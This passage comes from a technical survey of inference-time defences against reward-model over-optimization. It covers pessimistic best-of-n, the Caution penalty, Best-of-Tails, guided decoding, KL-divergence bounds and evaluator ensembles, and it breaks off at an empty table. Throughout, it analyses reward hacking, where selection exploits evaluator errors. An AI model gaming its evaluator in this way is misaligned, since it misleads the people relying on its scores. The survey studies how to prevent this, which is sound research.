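The comparison gives the pessimistic method an advantage, because the researchers report results for its best β but fix best-of-n at 8,192 responses. They say the two methods perform similarly when n is well tuned, and attribute this to the answers being either right or wrong. A very small β turns the pessimistic rule into best-of-n, so the pessimistic method's loss to best-of-n with Mistral 7B and ARMO-RM suggests that they did not try small enough values of β for such a good evaluator.

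In further tests with Mistral 7B, a wide range of β reduced over-optimization, but preventing it entirely usually required tuning β. A small trial on 128 open-ended questions, judged by GPT-4o mini, was too noisy to tell the methods apart.

### Caution: penalizing unfamiliar responses

InferenceTimePessimism uses the same ε for every response to a prompt, so it cannot distinguish an unusual response that the reward model overrates from one whose score is accurate. *Caution*, the method in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimates the risk of an inflated score separately for each response from the reward model's internal representations.

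It adapts a technique that rewards curiosity in learning agents. A small network learns to predict the output of a fixed network in familiar situations, and the agent earns a bonus wherever the prediction fails, because failure suggests that the situation is new. Caution turns the bonus into a penalty:

1. The base model answers a set of training prompts. No one has to label the answers.
2. The first ten layers of the reward model turn each answer into a set of internal features.
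3. A small predictor network learns to reproduce those features from the text.
4. At selection time, the system measures the squared difference between predicted and actual features and subtracts a multiple of it from the reward model's score.

The researchers first put the score and the prediction error, which serves as the penalty, on the same scale. A weight from 0 (score only) to 1 (penalty only) then sets the mix.

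The experiments used Llama 3.2 3B as the base model and an OASST reward model. The predictor learned from at most 5,000 examples, all from GSM8K. The other two test sets, MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning puzzles), were therefore new to it. The table shows accuracy in percent, first at the best n and then at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
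|---|---|---|---|
| Score only (plain best-of-n) | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Score and penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty only | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K, caution protects 9.6 points of accuracy at n = 512. This comes with no offsetting loss, since caution reaches 81.1 percent, while plain best-of-n reaches 79.3 percent at its best n. The 15.5 percent improvement that the paper also mentions is relative and compares caution at its best n with plain best-of-n at n = 512.

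On the other two test sets, caution still gave 1.6 and 9.3 points of protection, but it ended 1.4 and 6.3 points below the best result of plain best-of-n. The penalty alone did better than the combination on both sets, so adding the reward model's score made selection worse. The researchers suggest that the problems were too hard for the reward model and that it relied on misleading surface patterns instead. As with SHP-Large on the harmlessness prompts, replacing the reward model is the better remedy.

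The result on BigBench-Hard also shows that a weight suited to one task may be too low for another. The best weight on GSM8K was 0.8, which counts the penalty about four times as heavily as the score. Accuracy at n = 512 was 72.5 percent with a weight of 0.2, 76.0 with 0.4, 80.2 with 0.6 and 81.0 with 0.8.

### Does caution reward familiar formatting?

The penalty largely favours responses in the required format. Responses to the GSM8K prompt were supposed to give the final number after a row of hash signs. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer without the hash signs first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. In another, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the required format from 976th to first. The researchers themselves describe the penalty as favouring compliance with the format, and note that on easier problems most responses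 contain the correct answer but some present it in the wrong format, which the penalty filters out.

Answer format may also explain much of the gain on BigBench-Hard. Many of its questions are multiple choice or yes-or-no, so random guessing would get far more than 1.7 percent right. An accuracy that low suggests that the reward model gave high scores to answers that the grading program could not parse. If so, discarding wrongly formatted answers might provide much of the benefit, but the paper does not compare caution with this simpler method.

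Enforcing the format is useful in itself when software has to read the answer. In essays or advice, the same preference could penalize a response simply for being original. All three test sets have checkable answers, so the results do not show how often this would happen.

In versions of the method where the predictor learned to reproduce the output of a network with random weights instead of the reward model's features, accuracy at n = 512 never rose above 74.9 percent. This suggests that the penalty depends on features the reward model has learned. A more accurate predictor did not help either, since the penalty cannot single out strange responses if the predictor reproduces their features too. Versions that copied the reward model's architecture had about half the prediction error of the simpler ones, but their accuracy at n = 512 was 78.4 to 80.2 percent, compared with 81.3 to 82.2 percent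 for the simpler ones.

The paper proves that caution beats plain best-of-n by a margin that grows with √(log n). The proof assumes that quality depends linearly on certain features, that the score is exactly right about those features, and that all its errors come from features absent from the predictor's training data. If the evaluator is wrong about ordinary responses, for example because it overrates a common style, the penalty cannot detect the error.

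### Best-of-Tails: adjusting the amount of pessimism to each prompt

*Best-of-Tails*, by three researchers at JPMorganChase, chooses between the exponential weights of soft best-of-n and linear weights for each prompt. With scores between 0 and 1 in order from highest to lowest, it calculates

κ = (1/K) · Σᵢ log( (1 − r₍K+1₎) / (1 − r₍ᵢ₎) ),

where the sum covers the top K responses and K is about √n. This is the *Hill estimator*, a standard statistic for extreme values. A large κ means that many responses score near the maximum. The paper calls this a heavy tail, a different use of the term from the heavy-tailed errors in the section on testing the score.

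The method then sets

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀)

and returns a response from the pool with probability proportional to

(1 + (α − 1)λr)^(1/(α−1)).

As α approaches 1, this weight becomes exp(λr), as in soft best-of-n. At α = 2 it is 1 + λr, which grows linearly. The constant κ₀ is the median of κ over the prompts, so a typical prompt has an α of 1.5.

Suppose κ₀ is 0.5 and the five highest scores in a pool of 16 responses are 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80. Then K is 4, κ is 1.84 and α is 1.79. If the five highest scores are instead 0.70, 0.66, 0.63, 0.61 and 0.60, κ is 0.14 and α is 1.22. When λ is high, a response that scores 0.9 is about 1.7 times as likely to be selected as one that scores 0.6 if α is 1.79, and about 6 times as likely if α is 1.22.

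The paper justifies this rule with a bound on regret. When many candidates score near the maximum, stronger selection adds little to the score and mainly increases the risk from errors. Exponential weights are better at picking out high scores when they are rare.

The experiments in *Best-of-Tails* used the same four reward models as Huang and colleagues. The paper plots the results as curves but gives no table of accuracies. Its method outperformed all the others on competition mathematics with Mistral 7B and Gemma-RM. It matched plain best-of-n on multiple-choice questions with Llama 3 3B and Llama-RM, and stayed close to the pessimistic rule on school mathematics with Gemma 2 2B and Gemma-RM. On open-ended instructions, with quality measured by another reward model, it kept its gains in large pools while plain and soft best-of-n declined.

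### Is the chi-squared rule too cautious?

The abstract of *From Curiosity to Caution* describes earlier attempts to keep selection close to the base model as "heavy-handed" and too conservative to benefit from extra compute. Adam Block, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on InferenceTimePessimism. The paper mainly objects that the chi-squared rule penalizes every departure from the base model in the same way, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong there. It adds that the rule seldom beats best-of-n with a well-chosen n. The curves in *Best-of-Tails* support this criticism, since the pessimistic rule stops improving early.

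Some of Huang and colleagues' own results support the criticism. On one school mathematics problem, ARMO-RM scored some correct answers above every incorrect one, so plain best-of-n would always succeed with enough candidates. They acknowledge that their method may be too conservative in such cases.

Taken together, though, their tables show little harm from the pessimistic method. Across 44 combinations of base model, task and reward model, it beat best-of-n in 28, lost in 15 and tied in one. It was ahead in 10 of 11 combinations with OASST, the weakest evaluator, but in only 4 of 11 with ARMO-RM. If the standard errors are independent, its only clear loss was with Mistral 7B and ARMO-RM on school mathematics. Best-of-n used a fixed n of 8,192, so this is a comparison with a large, untuned pool and does not contradict the point about a well-chosen n.

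The evidence from *Best-of-Tails* is weaker than it looks, because its formula for the pessimistic rule leaves out the threshold τ. For the five scores in the first table, InferenceTimePessimism with β = 0.05 returns the top response 90 percent of the time. The formula in *Best-of-Tails* returns it 32 percent of the time at the same setting, and at most a third of the time at any setting. With percentile scores and a large pool, weights proportional to the score give the same output as best-of-2. If the experiments used the formula as printed, the early plateau shows the limits of that formula, not of the method Huang and colleagues designed.

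*From Curiosity to Caution* compares caution directly with the chi-squared rule on GSM8K and reports that caution resists over-optimization better. This does not conflict with the proof that no method can beat the limit of order ε√C, because that proof assumes the worst possible errors and applies only to methods that see nothing beyond scores and probabilities. Caution also uses the reward model's internal features, and it can do better if errors mostly occur on unfamiliar responses. But the detailed results all come from a reward model that fails badly in large pools, so they give little evidence of how much caution would hurt performance with a good one.

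In practice, the choice between the chi-squared rule and caution may depend on model access and computing resources. The chi-squared rule needs only the scores, so it works even if the deployer can reach the evaluator only through a paid service. Caution requires access to the reward model's internal layers and a trained predictor, and calculating the penalty takes about as much computation as scoring the response. Using both seems unnecessary, since the combination was about as stable as caution alone in the paper's comparison.

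## Limiting divergence while the text is being generated

*Guided decoding* uses the evaluator while the model is generating text, whereas the selection rules described so far apply only to finished responses. A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a guided decoder favours tokens or short passages that seem likely to lead to a high score. Many small shifts can add up to a response that the base model would almost never write, so limiting divergence matters even more here than in best-of-n.

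### One step with three possible tokens

Let p(z) be the base model's probability that the next token is z, given the prompt and the text so far. Let V(z) be an estimate of the score that the finished response will receive if z comes next. The decoder draws the next token with probability proportional to

p(z) · exp(V(z)/β).

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) derives this rule, which is the tilted distribution of soft best-of-n applied to a single token. Again, β sets the weight of the KL penalty. Many papers use 1/β instead and call it the reward weight or reward strength.

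Suppose the model is answering the earlier question about red wine on a cotton shirt and has written "To get the stain out, first". The evaluator overrates answers that recommend ironing.

| Next token | Base probability | Estimated score V | Probability at β = 1 | Probability at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blot | 70% | 0.4 | 64% | 7% |
| rinse | 25% | 0.6 | 28% | 19% |
| iron | 5% | 0.9 | 8% | 74% |

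At this token, the KL divergence from the base model is 0.01 nats at β = 1 and 1.79 nats at β = 0.1. The divergence of a whole response is the sum of the average divergences at its tokens. If all 200 tokens of a response resembled this one, the total at β = 1 would be 2 nats, about the same as best-of-19. At β = 0.1, six such tokens would exceed 10 nats, the divergence of best-of-60,000.

### Where the estimated score comes from

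Evaluators normally grade finished responses, so guided decoding needs a way to score unfinished ones. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes reward-augmented decoding (Deng and Raffel, 2023), in which a reward model that reads only from left to right adjusts the token probabilities. Reading in one direction lets the reward model reuse its computations for earlier tokens.

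*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) applies an ordinary reward model to the unfinished text. At each step, this reward-guided search takes the base model's 10 or so most likely tokens, appends each one to the text and scores the result. It multiplies the score by a weight w, which plays the role of 1/β, and adds the product to the base model's value for the token. The decoder then picks the token with the highest total or draws one at random.

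This approach requires no new training but many evaluator calls. Generation took 1.9 times as long as usual with a 2.7-billion-parameter base model. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured 29.5 seconds per response with 10 candidate tokens per step and 54.7 seconds with 20. The extra candidates did not raise the average score.

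Mudgal and colleagues instead train a separate network, the *prefix scorer*, to predict the final score from a partial response. The base model writes the training responses and the reward model scores them, so no further human labels are needed. The target is the average score if the base model writes the rest. (Matching the tilted distribution over whole responses would require a different target, β times the logarithm of the average of exp(score/β), which gives more weight to the best continuations.)

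In their tests, the same prefix scorer also worked with a different base model. But the scorer agreed with human preferences on 63 percent of pairs, compared with 71 percent for the reward model it had learned from. Wang and colleagues could not get the method to work with Llama 3 8B. With one reward model, the score fell even under weak steering, and with another it rose by at most 0.06. Doubling the training data from 10,000 to 20,000 prompts did not help.

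*Decoding-time realignment*, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024, needs no evaluator during generation, but it requires a version of the base model already fine-tuned with a KL penalty. Ideally, the tuned model's probabilities are proportional to p · exp(r/β), so the score can be inferred from their ratio to the base model's probabilities. The decoder mixes the two models' log-probabilities, with weight s on the tuned model and 1 − s on the base model, which approximates a model trained with a penalty of β/s. In the wine example, mixing in a tuned model with β = 0.1 at s = 0.1 exactly reproduces the column for β = 1. Over a whole response, the match is only approximate. A deployer can use this method to weaken the effect of over-optimized tuning without retraining the model, but must run both models.

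### Short blocks or long ones

Mudgal and colleagues also tested a version of best-of-n that works block by block. The base model writes K continuations of M tokens each, and the system keeps the one with the highest prefix score, then repeats the process from there. Each block adds no more divergence than the best-of-n formula gives for n = K. The table shows the effect for a 128-token response with K = 4. In every row, the base model generates 512 tokens in total.

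| Block length M | Evaluator calls | Upper bound on KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 (plain best-of-4) | 4 | 0.6 |
| 32 | 16 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 64 | 10.2 |
| 1 | 512 | 81 |

The last figure is far too high in practice, because the same token often appears several times among the four candidates. Still, shorter blocks do allow much stronger selection for the same amount of generated text. In a test where the score was the length of the response, 6 candidates per block achieved about the same length and divergence as best-of-50.

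*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* explains this advantage with a simplified model, in which tokens are independent and a response's score is the average of its tokens' scores. To raise that average by a fixed amount, best-of-n over whole responses needs exponentially more candidates as the response gets longer. If the system selects each token separately, the number of candidates needed per token does not depend on length.

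Suppose a response has 100 steps, each of which is good half the time. Generating two versions of each step and keeping the better one makes 75 percent of the steps good, which takes 200 short draws. Only about one in 3.5 million complete responses would have at least 75 good steps. The divergence is similar either way, at about 13 nats for the step-by-step choice and at most 14 for best-of-3.5-million. Most deployers who choose among whole responses stay well below that level because reaching it takes so many samples. Guided decoding removes this accidental protection because it can reach the same level with far fewer draws.

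The paper notes that tokens in real text are not independent of one another and that the text's score is almost certainly not a simple average. It adds that scoring every token with a large evaluator can take too much compute to be practical.

The evaluator may also score unfinished text inaccurately. According to *Merge and Guide* (2025), reward models trained on complete responses score partial ones less accurately because they don't account for what may follow. *Process reward models*, which grade intermediate steps, are more precise but work mainly in mathematics and programming, where the steps are clearly defined. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) adds that cutting a response mid-word can lower its score even when it is otherwise better. Ending blocks at the end of a sentence or reasoning step avoids that problem, but the evaluator must still score the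 response without its continuation.

Mudgal and colleagues found that shorter blocks generally gave a lower win rate at the same divergence. They did not test blocks longer than 32 tokens, because the savings over best-of-n would disappear.

### Drafting with a smaller model

Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, reduce the cost by letting a small *draft model* write most of the text. For each reasoning step, the method works as follows:

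1. The draft model writes n versions of the step.
2. A process reward model scores each version, and the base model calculates how probable it finds each one. Checking existing text takes the base model much less time than writing it.
3. The system adds β · log(p/p_draft) to each score, where p and p_draft are the two models' probabilities of that version.
4. It draws one version by soft best-of-n, using the adjusted scores.
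5. If that version's adjusted score is below 0.5, the base model writes n versions itself, and the system draws one of them by soft best-of-n.

The adjustment in step 3 lowers the score of wording that the draft model generates more often than the base model does, so the result approximates the base model's tilted distribution instead of the draft model's.

With a 1.7-billion-parameter draft model, a 14-billion-parameter base model and 16 versions per step, the system completed 0.83 steps per second, compared with 0.55 for soft best-of-n with the base model alone. Its accuracy was about 3 percent lower in relative terms. Because its solutions had slightly more steps, it took about 26 percent less time per problem; the largest saving in any setting was 28 percent.

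The paper also proves that the distribution in steps 1 to 4 comes arbitrarily close to its target as n grows. But at the experiments' settings (β = 0.05 and scores between 0 and 1), the proof requires more than 10¹⁷ versions per step to guarantee a divergence of 1 nat or less from the target, even if the two models are identical. The support for the method therefore comes from the experiments. In one example, the system rejected correct steps because the base model would have worded them differently. The likelihood penalty in regularized best-of-n has the same weakness.

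Guided speculative inference mainly saves time. It targets the same tilted distribution as soft best-of-n, so its protection against a flawed evaluator still depends on β.

### True quality under stronger steering

Few experiments increase the strength of steering and measure quality with anything other than the score used for steering. Khanov and colleagues report an average score 19.56 percent above that of greedy decoding, which always picks the base model's most likely token, but they used the same reward model to guide the search and grade the results. For this base model, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, they had GPT-4 compare responses at only one steering weight, w = 1.5. GPT-4 rated the guided responses as good as or better than the greedy ones on 64 percent of 300 prompts. The figure was only 54 to 55 percent against two common forms of random sampling. Since ties count in favour of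 the guided responses, guided decoding and random sampling may have been about equal.

When Khanov and colleagues raised w too far, even the steering score fell. Wang and colleagues call this *over-steering* and distinguish it from reward hacking, in which the score keeps rising while quality falls. A deployer can detect over-steering from the scores alone but needs another measure of quality to detect reward hacking.

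The clearest test comes from Wang and colleagues, who applied reward-guided search to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model at four strengths (1/β = 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2). GPT-4 compared the responses to 300 prompts with the base model's. At the lowest strength, they saw no reward hacking. As the strength increased, the average score rose, but the share of responses that GPT-4 rated at least as good as the base model's fell below 40 percent.

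They then capped the score of each candidate token at 5 or at 2. Both caps lowered the average score and raised GPT-4's ratings at the higher strengths. With the cap at 2, reward hacking did not occur at any strength tested. The test covers one base model and relies on another language model's judgement, but it shows that limiting the score can preserve quality.

Theory gives one reason to expect this. If all scores lie between 0 and B, tilting the distribution can make a response at most exp(B/β) times as likely as before, so the KL divergence is at most B/β. In the experiment, though, the cap applied to each token. Even with scores between 0 and 2, 1/β = 2 would allow up to 4 nats per token, or hundreds over a response, so the bound cannot fully explain the result.

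A cap can also remove useful differences between good responses. In a test with controlled decoding, the cap lowered the average score from 3.10 to 2.96, almost the same as the base model's 2.95. With reward-guided search, the average rose slightly, from 3.26 to 3.29. These scores come from the same reward model that steered generation, so they don't show the effect on true quality.

Wang and colleagues propose replacing the cap with a smooth threshold, set separately for each prompt, that moves scores well above it close to B and scores well below it close to 0. GPT-4 rated the results as good as or better than those of ordinary guided decoding in 59 to 75 percent of comparisons. For these comparisons, the researchers chose the steering strength at which ordinary guided decoding worked best before hacking or over-steering began, so the results give little evidence about stronger steering.

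Other studies cover parts of the question:

- Mudgal and colleagues had a larger PaLM 2 model judge how helpful and harmless the responses were. Steering single tokens helped little, and choosing between blocks helped much more, but neither matched plain best-of-n at the same divergence. They focused on divergences below 10 nats because earlier work had found clear signs of overfitting beyond that.
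- Geuter and colleagues measured accuracy against answer keys with up to 256 versions per step. The version of their method without step 5 was still improving at 256. Since β stayed fixed, a larger n brought the output closer to the same tilted distribution but could not push it much further.
- *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) revises text segment by segment, using the reward model's gradients to find changes that raise the score. As the computing budget grew, the score of plain best-of-n rose while its accuracy fell. The score of the gradient method stayed within a stable range.

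### Can a small divergence hide a large exploit?

The usual argument for limiting KL divergence is that evaluators are most reliable on text similar to the base model's. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) supports this argument with a proof that results deviate further from the ideal as the score's error grows and the KL penalty shrinks.

A very small KL divergence protects average quality. If quality lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in its average to √(KL/2), so at 0.02 nats the average can fall by at most 0.1. But guided decoding often reaches several nats, and from 2 nats upwards the limit is at least 1, which no longer rules out any change.

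Because KL divergence is an average, it can also stay small when a rare but dangerous answer becomes much more likely. Suppose the base model gives such an answer once in a million responses and steering raises this to once in a hundred, a 10,000-fold increase. The KL divergence is only 0.08 nats. The chi-squared divergence, calculated with the factor of ½ from the previous section, would be about 50, so a penalty based on it would be much larger.

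In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the base model's scores have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential, some distributions have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target.

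For example, suppose the base model exceeds a high score t with probability 1/t³, and steering raises this probability to 10/t while leaving everything else in its original proportions. The extreme scores then contribute at least 10 points to the average. The table compares the KL divergence this requires with the divergence required for an exponential tail, where the original probability is exp(−t).

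| Score t | New probability of exceeding t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

When scores have a heavy tail, the same gain in average score takes less and less divergence as it comes from rarer, more extreme scores. If those extreme scores are due to errors, true quality does not improve, because nearly all responses are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues also prove that a model that writes one token at a time can produce such a distribution of responses.

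The theorem does not show that a decoder would find these responses. Kwa and colleagues describe the harmful distributions as one family among many that score well. Random sampling would almost never produce a response with a probability of one in a trillion, but a search that builds text token by token towards a higher score is more likely to find one.

If the scores have light tails, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in score. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B, on 30,000 random token sequences each. They also tested Starling on 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, which would make them light-tailed, except that Starling's results on random tokens were ambiguous.

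They then searched for token sequences to which Starling gave unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1 percent of responses would require 13.35 nats of divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03, so it is a very poor exploit. The search covered only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it cannot rule out better ones.

A score bounded between 0 and 1 cannot have the infinite average that the theorem requires, and Kwa and colleagues agree that bounding the score prevents the catastrophic case. The bound must apply to each response's score, not to the average. Bounding can also do harm when extreme outcomes matter. For instance, a stock-trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to keep a huge loss from growing.

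Bounding the scores does not prevent ordinary over-optimization. In the earlier example, where the top-scoring 1 percent of outputs are worthless, the percentile scores lie between 0 and 1, but selecting from many candidates still ruins the output.

**Errors that depend on quality.** Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality itself has no upper limit. Yet Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors and quality are related in practice, so that text with a large error also tends to be worse.

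The paper gives an example in which scoring errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Quality has a standard normal distribution, and only responses within one standard deviation of the average have scoring errors. The highest scores then come almost entirely from this mediocre group, so stronger selection cannot raise average quality above 1, the group's upper edge. (The paper gives this limit as 0, but it is 1 when the errors are normal.) Checking for a light tail or a small KL divergence does not reveal such a flaw. Finding it requires trusted quality labels for high-scoring responses, including some written by the guided decoder, because the base model may almost never produce such responses.

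## Combining several evaluators

All the measures so far rely on a single evaluator's score. A deployer can also score each response with several evaluators and combine the results. A response that exploits an error in one evaluator may still get a low score from the others. This helps only to the extent that the evaluators make different errors.

### Rules for merging scores

Suppose m evaluators have each scored the same response. The usual ways to merge their scores are:

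- the mean;
- the median, or a vote in which each evaluator backs its favourite candidate;
- the minimum, also called worst-case optimization;
- the mean minus a penalty for disagreement, which is a multiple c of the scores' variance or standard deviation;
- a weighted sum, in which more reliable evaluators count for more.

These rules can pick different winners from the same scores, as the following example shows.

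| Candidate | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 | Mean | Median | Votes | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.70 | **0.90** | **2** | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 1 | **0.65** | **0.66** |
| C | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 | **0.75** | 0.80 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

A weighted sum that counts evaluator 3 eight times as heavily as each of the others also picks B. The right rule depends on why evaluator 3 scores A low. If the low score reflects a real flaw, the median and the vote disregard it, but if A is a good answer scored wrongly, the minimum rejects the best candidate.

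The variance penalty's weight, c, needs to be chosen with care because its effect depends on the scale of the scores. Here the variances are only 0.012 for C and 0.0006 for B, so maximizing the mean minus c times the variance selects C until c exceeds 6.

When the scores of five evaluators are averaged, a bad response can still be selected because one evaluator scored it extremely high. Using the minimum score fails only if every evaluator overrates the same bad response. If each evaluator does so 10 percent of the time, all five do so in one case in 100,000 when their errors are independent, but in one case in ten when they share the same error.

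The scores also need a common zero point. Reward models usually learn from comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all scores for that prompt does not affect training. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the minimum and median across reward models are therefore meaningless if each model has a different constant. They added a small training penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero. If the reward models are already trained, a deployer can instead take each model's average score over the candidate responses to a prompt and subtract it from that model's scores.

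### The first experiments with reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with an *ensemble*, a group of evaluators whose scores are merged. They trained five reward models of 44 million parameters on the same data. The models differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the gold score, and n went up to 12,500. In one version, they made a quarter of the training labels false to imitate disagreement among human raters.

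At n = 12,500, the ensembles' gold scores were about 30 percent higher than the average for single reward models, and about 75 percent higher when a quarter of the labels were false. The minimum and the mean minus variance showed no over-optimization with or without the false labels, but the plain mean still over-optimized with them. These gains were measured at the largest n, so they mainly show how well ensembles protect against over-optimization, and show little about how much capability is lost. Ensembles of four or five models worked noticeably better than ensembles of three, and the benefit remained with reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, nearly the size of the base model.

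Eisenstein and colleagues at Google tested whether different seeds in the last stage of training make the evaluators different enough. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes. For each task, they then fine-tuned each one into a reward model five times, which gave 25 reward models per size. A *fine-tune ensemble* contains five reward models built on the same pretrained model, and a *pretrain ensemble* contains five built on different ones. Unlike Coste and colleagues, they trained on real human preferences for two of their three tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and giving helpful answers.

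The table shows the percentage of cases in which the selected response beat an ordinary response from the base model, according to a larger reward model. Each ensemble uses the mean of its members' scores.

| Reward model size | Summaries, n = 64: single | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble | Helpfulness, n = 32: single | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
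| 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

Both kinds of ensemble beat single reward models, and pretrain ensembles did best throughout. On summaries, though, five reward models of 770 million parameters each did no better than a single model of 3 billion, even though the five together are slightly larger. In a second check with PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the preference data, single reward models were again worse on both tasks, but the two kinds of ensemble differed clearly only on summaries.

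The choice of combination rule mattered less than the choice of ensemble members. With the largest pretrain ensemble, the mean won 90.0 percent of comparisons on summaries, the mean minus standard deviation 89.5, the median 88.9 and the minimum 88.3. With the smallest reward models, the two cautious rules, the minimum and the mean minus standard deviation, were slightly ahead of the mean. These results and those of Coste and colleagues suggest that cautious rules help when the evaluators are noisy or the pool is very large, and otherwise lower the win rate by a point or two.

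### Why related evaluators share errors

The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their scores differed on the responses that won a search. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, its own average score was 2.21 points higher than for a random summary. The increase was 1.96 points when measured by reward models built on the same pretrained model, and 1.68 points when measured by those built on other pretrained models. Reward models that shared a pretrained model with the selector therefore revealed less than half as much overstatement as those that did not.

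A likely reason is that a reward model gets most of its internal representation of text from pretraining. The preference data does not determine which features make a response good, and reward models that start with the same representation tend to learn to reward the same features.

Different pretraining doesn't remove every shared error either. When Eisenstein and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models against pretrain ensembles, about half of the helpful answers became lists, although only about 8 percent of the answers in the preference data were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and summaries from models trained for factual accuracy left out more of the numbers. Every member of the ensemble gave higher scores to outputs with these changes. Reinforcement learning changes the output much more than best-of-64 does, but a wide search with the same ensemble would select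 for the same features.

Coste and colleagues concluded that cautious ensembles practically eliminate over-optimization in best-of-n, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles only reduce reward hacking. The training data probably explains part of the difference. Randomly false labels are likely to mislead each reward model in a different way, because they contain no pattern. But every reward model can learn and exaggerate the patterns in human preferences, such as a slight preference for longer summaries.

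### How many independent evaluators a group is worth

Suppose each evaluator's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two evaluators have a correlation of ρ. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for the variance of the average error:

σ² · (1/m + ρ(m−1)/m) = σ²/m_eff, where m_eff = m / (1 + ρ(m−1)).

The *effective number* m_eff is the number of independent evaluators whose average would be as accurate as the average of the evaluators actually used. With a correlation of 0.5, four evaluators are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and even an unlimited number is equivalent to only 2.

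*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* translates correlation into accuracy for a question with two possible answers. Each evaluator gives log-odds in favour of the correct answer, which are normally distributed across questions with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of s. If any two evaluators have a correlation of η, the sum of their log-odds favours the correct answer with probability

Φ( √( m / (s²(1 + η(m−1))) ) ),

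where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With s = 1, this is simply Φ(√m_eff).

The next table applies this formula with s = 1. Its last two columns use the example from the first section, in which true quality and each evaluator's error both have a standard deviation of 1 and the system picks the best of 16 responses by average score.

| Evaluators | Correlation | Effective number | Accuracy with two answers | True quality of the winner | Overstatement |
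|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 84% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 98% | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 90% | 1.39 | 0.87 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 2 | 92% | 1.44 | 0.72 |

Each evaluator's error has a part specific to that evaluator and a bias shared by all of them. Averaging m evaluators reduces the variance from the specific parts in proportion to 1/m but leaves the shared bias unchanged. Disagreement between evaluators depends only on the specific parts, so penalizing it does not correct a mistake they all make.

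Afrin and Shihab prove that a deployer cannot detect a shared error from the scores alone. If every evaluator overrates confident answers by 0.2, the scores are the same as if confident answers really were 0.2 better. To tell the two cases apart, the deployer needs information from outside the evaluators, such as trusted labels from an audit set.

They also tested five evaluators on school mathematics problems, with 32 candidates per problem from a very small language model. The plain mean selected a correct answer on 10.0 percent of the 120 test problems, compared with 7.5 percent for the evaluator that had done best on separate data. The minimum and three more elaborate rules reached between 9.2 and 10.8 percent. All these differences from the mean were within the margin of error. Over all possible groups, five evaluators selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than one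 did, with a 95 percent interval from 0.3 to 5.8. About 37 percent of the problems had a correct candidate in the pool, and even the best rule failed to select one for most of those problems.

### Panels of language-model judges

Judges from different companies have different pretraining, so their errors might differ more than those of reward models with a common origin. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In three of the four tests, the judges decided how two sentences were related or which explanation was more plausible, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. In the fourth, RewardBench, they picked the better of two responses.

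| Test | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
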